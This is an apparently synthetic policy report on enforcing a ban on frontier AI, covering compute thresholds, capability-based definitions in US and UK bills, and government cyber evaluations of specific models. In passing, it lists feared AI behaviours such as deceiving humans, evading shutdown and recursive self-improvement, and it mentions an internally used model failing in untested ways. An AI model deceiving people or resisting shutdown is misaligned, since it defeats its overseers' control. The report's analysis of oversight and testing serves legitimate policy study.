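# National technical capacity to define and enforce a ban on frontier AI

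## What must a state be able to do to enforce a ban?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A few firms, mostly American or Chinese, make these models. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and members of the public have asked governments to ban the most advanced models or superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. No major government has enacted such a ban. If one did, an existing body, or one close to it, would probably enforce it: the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States, the European Commission's AI Office, or the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The enforcer's tasks would depend on how companies make frontier models, because each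 stage of the process leaves different evidence.

### How companies make a frontier model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the network's output. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips perform.

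Developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and it gradually learns their patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Post-training then turns this base model into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The same experts say post-training needs only a moderate amount of compute, yet they attribute a growing share of recent gains to it and to letting models compute for longer when they answer. An authority that monitored only pre-training would therefore miss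 part of what makes a model capable.

Before any customer sees the model, the company's own staff use it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment and expect the most advanced systems to be used first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use such models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that while staff were using a model trained for long-running tasks, the company saw failures that its tests had not captured. It paused access and later restored some of it.

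Release is the last stage. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them for anyone to download, in which case nobody can recall them.

Each stage from pre-training to internal use leaves less evidence than the one before it. Pre-training uses a huge number of chips for weeks, along with the electricity to run them. An authority could measure that chip time in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), a unit that appears in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Pre-training also produces records, including the model's architecture, the settings, the data, and snapshots of the weights saved during training. Reinforcement learning leaves the same kinds of evidence on a smaller scale. Internal use leaves activity logs on the company's own machines, and its chip time looks like any other computing job from outside. Release makes the product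 publicly visible.

### The five tasks

Enforcement comes down to five tasks, and each depends on the ones before it.

| Task | Skills | Access | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define what is banned | Measuring compute; testing what models can do | Data on past runs and the models that came out of them | A clear line, and a power to move it |
| Find those who build it | Tracing chip sales; reading power use; intelligence work | Sales records, electricity data, insiders | Duties to report; protection for whistleblowers |
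| Inspect them | Engineers who can read training code and logs | Buildings, chips, records, weights, staff | A right to enter and to demand records |
| Order a stop | Judgement on incomplete evidence | Whoever controls the chips | A binding order that takes effect at once, with penalties |
| Check that the stop holds | Hardware and forensic expertise | A continuing presence, and sight of other sites | Powers that last as long as the ban |

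Much of the detailed work on these tasks comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose researchers want governments to be able to halt AI development. They have an interest in calling a halt feasible and delay dangerous, but their technical grading is still the most useful available. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of several dozen tools as high, medium or low, where high means that no technological hurdle remains and low means that not even a working prototype exists.

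On definition, they rate a compute threshold (a number of training operations above which a rule applies) as high and a capability threshold as medium. Counting operations is easier than judging capability, but a compute threshold must also specify which operations count. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, counts the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that if a law controls only compute, progress continues through better data and algorithms.

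Finding the builders of frontier AI is easier now than it may be later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that most AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres. It adds that inspectors could know where 95 per cent of the chips are and still miss enough for one large training run. Very little of the search would resemble the work of an AI laboratory. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would carry it out by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption data, whistleblower reports and surprise inspections.

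Inspection is difficult because the same chips both train new models and run finished ones (inference). Chips could in principle issue signed records of their work, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, and software could use these records to tell pre-training from post-training or ordinary use. In July 2025 Barnett, Scher and Abecassis rated monitoring through chip hardware as low and periodic visits to data centres as high, so for now inspectors have to go in person. In one method, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the operator hands over the full record of the training run. Inspectors then repeat segments of it in a data centre that both sides trust and check that they get the weights the company claims. To do this, a state needs people who could have carried out the run themselves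 and a legal right to see the company's most valuable secrets.

A state has to order a halt before training ends. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model, so after training the state would have to track down a file instead of closing a data center. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Pre-training lasts weeks or months, and in that time the state has to notice the run, understand it and act.

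Checking that the stop holds may be the hardest of the five. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and engineers save more copies throughout. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and notes that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outside thief could. A state that trusts no monitoring device can use a crude method that works, which is to switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they are off. This also ends every harmless service those chips were providing.

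A hypothetical case shows how the tasks depend on one another. Suppose a law forbids any training run above 10^25 operations. A company uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training in a well-known data centre, then 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning using rented chips in another city, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25. If the law counts only pre-training, the run is legal. If the law counts both but officials don't know about the rented chips, the run appears legal. If they know about the chips but have no right to the logs, they can suspect a breach but cannot calculate the total. If they can calculate it but need a court order that takes two months, the run finishes first. Even if the order arrives in time and the company obeys it at both sites, an employee with a recent copy of the weights can continue training at a third.

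### Who holds which powers

Public bodies that deal with AI differ in what they can do to a company that refuses to cooperate. A research body tests models with the company's consent. A regulator can compel a company to hand over information or change its conduct, usually under threat of a fine. Security agencies (police, prosecutors and intelligence services) can search in secret, seize equipment or bring criminal charges, depending on the agency.

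The UK's AISI is a research body. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government paper that announced it under its earlier name, states that it "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions and that it would exchange information voluntarily. CAISI, a testing and standards centre in the US Commerce Department, is also a research body. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists "no regulatory powers" among the traits shared by the original British, American and Japanese institutes. The EU's AI Office is a regulator, with authority over general-purpose models under the AI Act. China's CAC is also a regulator, chiefly of public-facing AI services.

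Companies may show less to a research body if it moves up this scale and gains the power to fine them. That could undermine the role British ministers hoped their institute could play, as a trusted intermediary between companies and governments. A research body can help define what the ban covers and examine whatever a company offers, but it cannot find a company that hides. A ban would need all three kinds of body, and some way to get technical findings to people who can act on them within days.

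### Training or release, for good or for now

A ban can forbid a company to release a model to others or to train it at all. The argument for banning only release is that testers can then examine a finished system instead of guessing what a training run will produce. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training leads to dangerous capabilities, so they propose a deliberately low training limit of 10^24 operations. That limit would outlaw new runs the size of the one behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, and plenty of harmless work.

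A release ban leaves the model in existence, so the developer's staff can go on using it, including to build its successor, and thieves can steal it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that what a company does with its best model in private shapes what it sells later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the risks of building and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

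A law that regulates "deployment" may not clearly cover a company's internal use of its own systems. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public release. But the 2026 study of internal deployment gaps argues that blurred boundaries between exempt research and regulated deployment could let working internal systems escape the rules entirely. Even where the word might cover internal use, a company's lawyers will contest it, and a month of argument could last longer than the run itself.

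A release ban is easier to enforce than a training ban, but weaker. The state needs to do little more than monitor the market, at least until somebody leaks the weights. To enforce a training ban, the state needs access to data centres before any product exists. If it misses the training and a dangerous model exists, it must also control inference, which means monitoring every cluster big enough to run the model, including very small ones.

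The length of a ban also affects what a state must be able to do to enforce it. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A later statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely along with strong public support. Both texts appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a US bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the American legislators Sanders and Casar, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI until a new agency has rules in place.

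A pause until rules exist can work by freezing a few known companies, but writing those rules and judging when they are good enough takes the same scarce experts. A ban that lasts for decades has to keep up as training gets cheaper. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall about threefold each year, the bottom of the range of 3 to 60 that Barnett reports. At that rate, the operations needed would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and training that takes 100,000 of today's chips would take about two. Scher and colleagues doubt that any authority could monitor machines that common, so their draft treaty also restricts research that makes training cheaper.

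## Where could the law draw the line?

A ban could limit training compute, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does at 10^24 operations. It could also forbid systems that have certain capabilities, or punish developers for what they set out to build. The fullest American proposal combines a numerical limit, a list of capabilities and a test of the offender's state of mind, and each part would need a different kind of enforcer.

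### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced this bill as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill combines two permanent prohibitions with a pause.

The prohibition in the title covers "artificial superintelligence". Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release, defines this as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar used a wider definition, which covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. A company already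 selling a strong chatbot would have struggled with the earlier wording, but it has a decent defence under the later one because it is harder to prove that a system exceeds human performance than that it matches it.

American documents may also differ in what they mean by "superintelligence". The day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would write "super intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill uses the word in its older, much narrower sense.

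The other permanent prohibition covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and reports that the bill forbids owning or funding such systems. This clause could apply long before anyone builds a superintelligence. The sponsors write in their press release that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research towards smarter AI. If they are right, the permanent ban would cover some existing systems as soon as it took effect.

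The pause applies to "advanced" systems, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes as generally those trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but on this description their makers could not retrain them, even to fix a security flaw. The length of the pause would therefore depend partly on how quickly the federal government hired the department's staff.

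After the pause, the department would run a licensing system in which companies submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. Officials could inspect powerful models and order dangerous ones to be taken off the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors also want the department to monitor frontier systems throughout their life, with advice from a board of AI experts, and to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

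A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that this applies only to company decision-makers and to individuals outside companies. Other employees would face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its assets, and HK01 reports that the government could dissolve it. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty".

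Neither version has become law. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, HK01 reports, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants her party to take up the ban on its first day in charge. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He would still face a president whose Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

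### Counting operations

A compute threshold is the easiest of these definitions to apply, because two people who start from different evidence should arrive at the same number. An engineer who knows the model can work from its size and training data. Training a standard language model that uses all its weights on every step takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 200 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who knows only the data centre can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. If 3,200 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, run for 90 days at 40 per cent of that speed, they perform about 10^25 operations. A large gap between the two estimates means that at least one is based on incomplete information.

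A compute total near the legal limit is inexact because it depends on how fast the chips ran. If those chips ran at 35 per cent of their rated speed, the total is 8.7 × 10^24 and the run is legal, but at 45 per cent it is 1.1 × 10^25 and the run is a crime under the American bill. A law can reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep logs and to treat any doubtful run as covered, but then companies control the evidence.

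Article 51 of the EU AI Act already sets a threshold at 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than that, which puts the model in the Act's category for models with systemic risk. Developers may cross this threshold, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that their model is an exception. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the category on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. This process works for a law that imposes duties on developers. Under a ban, a developer could finish training before anyone ruled on its request for an exemption, so it would have to make its case before starting the run.

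The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets its line at 10^26. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, the Secretary of Energy could change that definition only through a rule that Congress approved. The draft treaty sets lower limits, of 10^24 for training and 10^23 for post-training, and requires developers to declare runs that exceed 10^22. The amount of training compute that would trigger restrictions thus varies by a factor of 100 across the two Senate bills and the treaty, as one would expect if nobody knows where the danger starts.

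### How fast a threshold drifts

A fixed limit on operations allows more capable models as algorithms become more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. Barnett's range for this yearly factor is 3 to 60. The table shows how many operations today's 10^25 capability would take at yearly factors of 3, 10 and 60.

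| Years from now | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^19 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^16 |

The last figure in the right-hand column is about the number of operations the AI chip in a recent phone performs in several minutes, which is a reason to doubt that a rate of 60 could last five years. Even one year at that rate, though, would make a threshold ineffective. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would fall within the treaty's limit of 10^24 after about 25 months. That would take a year at a rate of 10 and about seven months at a rate of 60.

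The annual adjustment in the American bill is a response to this, but it works only if the secretary knows the rate and is willing to keep cutting. At a rate of 3 a year, the threshold has to fall by two thirds each time. If the secretary assumes a rate of 3 when the true rate is 10, the capability that the law permits grows 3.3-fold a year, or 37-fold in three years. Adjusting once a year is also slow. To keep the law from ever lagging by more than a factor of three, the secretary would have to adjust the threshold about every six months at a rate of 10 and about every three months at a rate of 60.

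Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms could also ban training runs that use old ones. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. If the threshold starts at 10^25 and falls threefold a year, it drops below that level after a little more than three years. The law would then forbid a beginner from repeating a nine-year-old experiment with nine-year-old methods, because regulators have to set the threshold as if everyone uses the best algorithms, including people who don't know them.

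### Testing what a system can do

A capability definition directly targets what people fear, but its wording causes problems even before testing starts. To apply it, someone has to obtain the model, choose the tests, give the model the tools a determined user would give it, and judge the results. Only specialists can do this, and their methods have weaknesses.

Whether a system "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" depends on which tasks are tested and which humans it is compared with. Suppose testers assemble 100 tasks and find that a system beats the average adult on 90, a trained professional on 55 and the best living specialist on 12. The system is clearly illegal if compared with the average adult, narrowly illegal if compared with the professional, and clearly legal if compared with the specialist. If the company persuaded a court to strike out ten of the tasks on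 which the system beat the professional, it would win only 45 of the remaining 90, which isn't most. An agency could settle the list and the human comparison by regulation. That would make the definition workable, but the list would become a target for lobbying and companies would know exactly which scores to stay under.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence more narrowly. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a superintelligence must exhibit "all of the characteristics" on a list, or be easy to modify so that it does. A defence lawyer has to rebut only one item. Prosecution is easier under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because either broad superiority to humans or the power to destroy or disempower humanity is enough.

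A British bill defines superintelligence without comparing it to humans. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Bills of this kind, which lack government backing, rarely become law, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes nearly identical words from the bill before Parliament.

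This definition identifies the harm directly, but it fits the concept badly. It might cover a fairly stupid program that adapts its attacks and keeps the police radio network down for a week, yet exclude a system that is far better than any human at physics but has no access to anything. Testers also can't run the decisive experiment, so they would have to argue from tests of smaller abilities about what the system could do to the army.

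The drafters seem to know this, because they also list four "precursor skills" that ministers must regulate: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. The system must have the skill "independently", but it can still meet that test if human involvement is only "nominal or perfunctory". Developers would have to take prescribed precautions, such as filtering training data, against any "material" improvement in these skills. An improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise would consider it meaningful. Courts could apply this standard using expert evidence, as they do in medical cases, but two honest experts could easily disagree about a particular model.

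### Judging what the developer intended

The British draft draws the line largely by an activity's purpose. It makes it an offence to engage in activities designed to develop or facilitate a superintelligence, whether intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk. Individuals face up to life in prison. Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must normally order the destruction of the weights, code and hardware involved.

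Police and prosecutors could enforce such a rule with the kinds of evidence they use in fraud or conspiracy cases, such as research plans, budgets, internal messages and witness testimony. They would not need access to a running model, and they could act before any chips start running, which is impossible with a capability test. Better algorithms wouldn't make the rule obsolete.

The weakness is that people control what they write down. Companies that now describe superintelligence as their goal would describe it as something else, and their engineers could continue the same work. A developer may also have no bad purpose. Someone who trains a model to write better software may get one that is better at breaking into it. The draft therefore relies on recklessness and makes it easier to prove. If a developer's work led to a material improvement in one of the four skills, the court presumes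 that there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating a superintelligence. The prosecutor must still show that the developer ignored the risk, or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary code is a defence to the intentional offence.

The draft also forbids one research goal outright, automated AI research and development. The ban covers a system if it sets or materially influences aims or methods of AI research that no person has "specified or approved" before each material stage. This leaves a loophole, because a laboratory could have an employee click "approve" at every stage and argue that a person was in charge. The clause on automated research lacks the wording in the precursor skills clause that disregards nominal human involvement.

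### Four hard cases

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose the large model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. It then writes a trillion tokens of training text at about 10^12 operations each, or 10^24 in total, and training the small model on that text takes another 4 × 10^24. The small model is under a 10^25 threshold even if the count includes generating the text, as it would under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, because the total is only 5 × 10^24. The model would cross that threshold only if the rule also counted the large model's own training, and such a rule is close to unworkable when the developer bought the text from a foreign company or collected it from the internet. The treaty's lower limit of 10^24 would catch this model. A capability test would give the same result however the model was trained, but only if someone thought to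 test a model that had crossed no threshold.

When a developer applies heavy reinforcement learning to a small base model, the total compute depends on which operations the law counts. Suppose pre-training takes 4 × 10^24 operations and reinforcement learning takes 8 × 10^24, three quarters of them used to generate the model's attempts. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, but a lawyer could argue that generating attempts is only running the model, which would reduce the total to 6 × 10^24. In Europe, the recital rules out this argument by counting all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities" of a model before deployment. The treaty's separate limit for post-training would stop this run at about one eightieth of its planned length. The American pause would treat similar projects very differently. It would forbid even an hour's fine-tuning of a model that had crossed 10^25,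 but allow a company to put 8 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning into a base model of 10^24.

A released model can also become more capable without further training if users connect it to software tools, run many copies together, or let it compute for longer on each problem. A compute threshold misses this because the training total stays the same. Testers can try to anticipate these gains by attaching the best tools they have, but they can't attach tools that don't exist yet. A capability law would therefore need repeat tests after release and someone who could be ordered to act if a test went badly, and with downloadable weights there may be no such person. It is also unclear who has committed the offence, since the developer released a legal model and the user who assembled the dangerous system trained nothing. The British draft has an offence of intentionally operating a superintelligence,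 which would at least cover a user who knew what the system could do.

A narrow scientific system above the threshold creates the opposite problem. Casar told Roll Call and other reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. But a model for designing drugs or forecasting weather that used 2 × 10^25 operations would fall under the bill's general definition of an advanced system, unless the full text or the department exempted it. The AI Act avoids this because its presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The problem is more immediate under the treaty's limit, since ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale trained in 2024, used slightly more than 10^24 operations. The weather model would easily pass a capability test. The protein model might not, and that result would probably be right, because skill at designing proteins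 is hard to separate from the precursor skill of designing biological weapons.

### A number or a test?

The strongest argument for a crude compute threshold is that a company or an inspector can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, whereas a capability test needs a model to exist. A threshold is also easier to defend in court. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and a defendant facing 20 years in prison would have good reason to bring that challenge. A number could survive it, while a phrase like "across most domains" might not, although the requirement of recklessness would help the government. Auditors can also check a compute total, while capability testing takes experts whom the laboratories also want to hire.

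Opponents reply that the line measures the wrong thing, and the hard cases support them, since it misses the distilled model and the model with new tools but catches the weather-forecasting model. Defenders can accept all of this. They can argue that a ban that stops some harmless projects costs money and delays useful work, but one that misses a single superintelligence has failed, and that an agency can grant exemptions on application. They can also set the line low, as Scher and colleagues do, so that it misses fewer dangerous models. But drift keeps pushing the line down towards ordinary research, and at some point the exemptions determine what is banned. Officials are then judging each project on its merits, which again means judging capability, but with less information.

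Supporters of capability tests want the law to forbid what is dangerous and permit the rest. A well-chosen test doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, and it lets regulators adjust the limit as they learn more. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety techniques improve, which would be impossible using operation counts alone.

The objection to a capability law is that a company already has the banned model by the time a test comes back positive. Testers can reduce the danger by examining snapshots during training and setting the alarm well below the level that the law forbids. This works if abilities grow smoothly between snapshots, but it works badly if the important gain comes from a later burst of reinforcement learning or from tools that the testers didn't have. A capability law also gives companies a reason not to test for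 a skill, since they can then say they didn't know the model had it. The British draft is meant to remove that incentive. It presumes the risk wherever a precursor skill has materially improved, and it directs courts to weigh any failure to act on test results or warnings.

I think a ban has to rely mainly on the compute threshold, because only that definition lets an official refuse a run before it begins, using evidence that the company cannot easily dispute. The threshold should count all the computation that goes into the model, including reinforcement learning and generating data. The agency can use capability tests for two things the threshold can't do: stopping a permitted run that is turning out more capable than expected, and measuring how much less computation is now needed to reach the same capability. If this year's runs of 3 × 10^24 operations score like last year's runs of 10^25,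 the threshold has to fall by about two thirds, and the agency has measured the rate instead of choosing one from a range of 3 to 60.

The law should consider purpose mainly in sentencing and in pursuing people who hide what they are doing. A company that splits one run into three to stay under the threshold has clearly shown its intent. The British draft adds useful rules that don't depend on a threshold. Designated suppliers of AI computing power would have to keep a register of their customers, recording how much each one receives and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. Every supplier would also have to report any suspicion that a customer was using its chips for a banned project. Small runs would still be hard to catch, and they matter more each year because a distilled model or a short run of reinforcement learning can fall below any threshold that leaves ordinary research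 alone.

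## Can government testers tell when a system has crossed the line?

A capability ban and a falling compute threshold both depend on tests of what models can do. AISI and CAISI publish the most detailed government test results. Many cover cyberattacks, where a computer can check whether an attack on a practice network worked. These tests can show that a model has an ability, but they are much worse at showing that it lacks one.

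### One test from start to finish

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute tested a checkpoint (one saved version of the model) supplied by Anthropic. AISI connected it to an agent program, which let the model run commands on a computer, read the output and decide what to do next.

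AISI then tested the agent in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with 32 steps between first reconnaissance and full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent started with access to the network, which had no active defenders. AISI ran ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

AISI scored the test by counting completed steps and plotting them against the number of tokens used. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of its attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all of them. The next best model, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI learned little about how it would handle the industrial part.

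AISI concluded that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

### What ten attempts can prove

About a month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the new checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. A government that had cleared the first checkpoint would have cleared a weaker system than the company now had under the same name.

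Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). For six in ten, the range is 26 to 88 per cent. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. If a law banned any model that could complete The Last Ones at least half the time, these ten attempts would not show whether either checkpoint was banned.

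Failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, and an attacker who fails can usually try again. To be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success.

More attempts would fix this but cost more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit, and a maximum below $60. At $10 each, 300 attempts at each of the 71 tasks in one AISI suite would cost about $213,000. A government can afford that, but it would have to pay again for every new checkpoint and every other dangerous skill.

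### A bigger budget gives a higher score

Running more attempts reduces sampling error but not the error from the token limit, because every attempt stops at the same point. A model that fails may have lacked the skill, or it may have run out of tokens before finishing.

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gave models released up to November 2025 much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

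AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a tester's token budget can matter to a legal line. It measures the 80 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. For the best current models on AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a law banned models with a horizon above 8 hours, the same model would be legal when tested with the smaller budget and illegal with the larger one. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could carry out the attack.

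The effect of a larger inference budget varies widely by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. On hard mathematics problems, ten times the usual budget added about 12 percentage points, although the set had only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. On medical questions, more than 600 times the usual budget added 0.3 points. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so those scores are lower bounds, and nobody knows how much higher the models could score.

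The rules of the test also affect the score. Letting a model submit more than one answer raised results by 6 to 17 points, depending on the subject. On one set of expert questions, the gain was 25 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues also found that 42 of 61 published sources reporting scores on the public tests used in their study gave no token limit. If a company and a government brought rival scores to court, the judge might have no way to know whether they had measured the same thing.

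A statute could set the budget, but legislators would have to decide which attacker's budget to use, and a hostile state can spend far more than a teenager. Irregular's idea of cost per success offers a way around this. The tester adds up the cost of every attempt and divides by the number of successes, so ten attempts at $90 each with three successes cost $300 per success. A law could ban models that complete a given attack for less than a stated sum, which would combine reliability and budget in one number. But computing gets cheaper, so a model could become illegal within a year without being changed.

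### Testing a model without the maker's help

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISSI, then still called CAISI, downloaded them and ran the model on servers it rented, so it could test the model without Z.ai's help. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. That was quick, but by then the weights had been public for a month.

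The table gives some of CAISSI's scores in per cent. The ± figures are standard errors, and doubling them gives a rough 95 per cent range.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser's code) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive (285 hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
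| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

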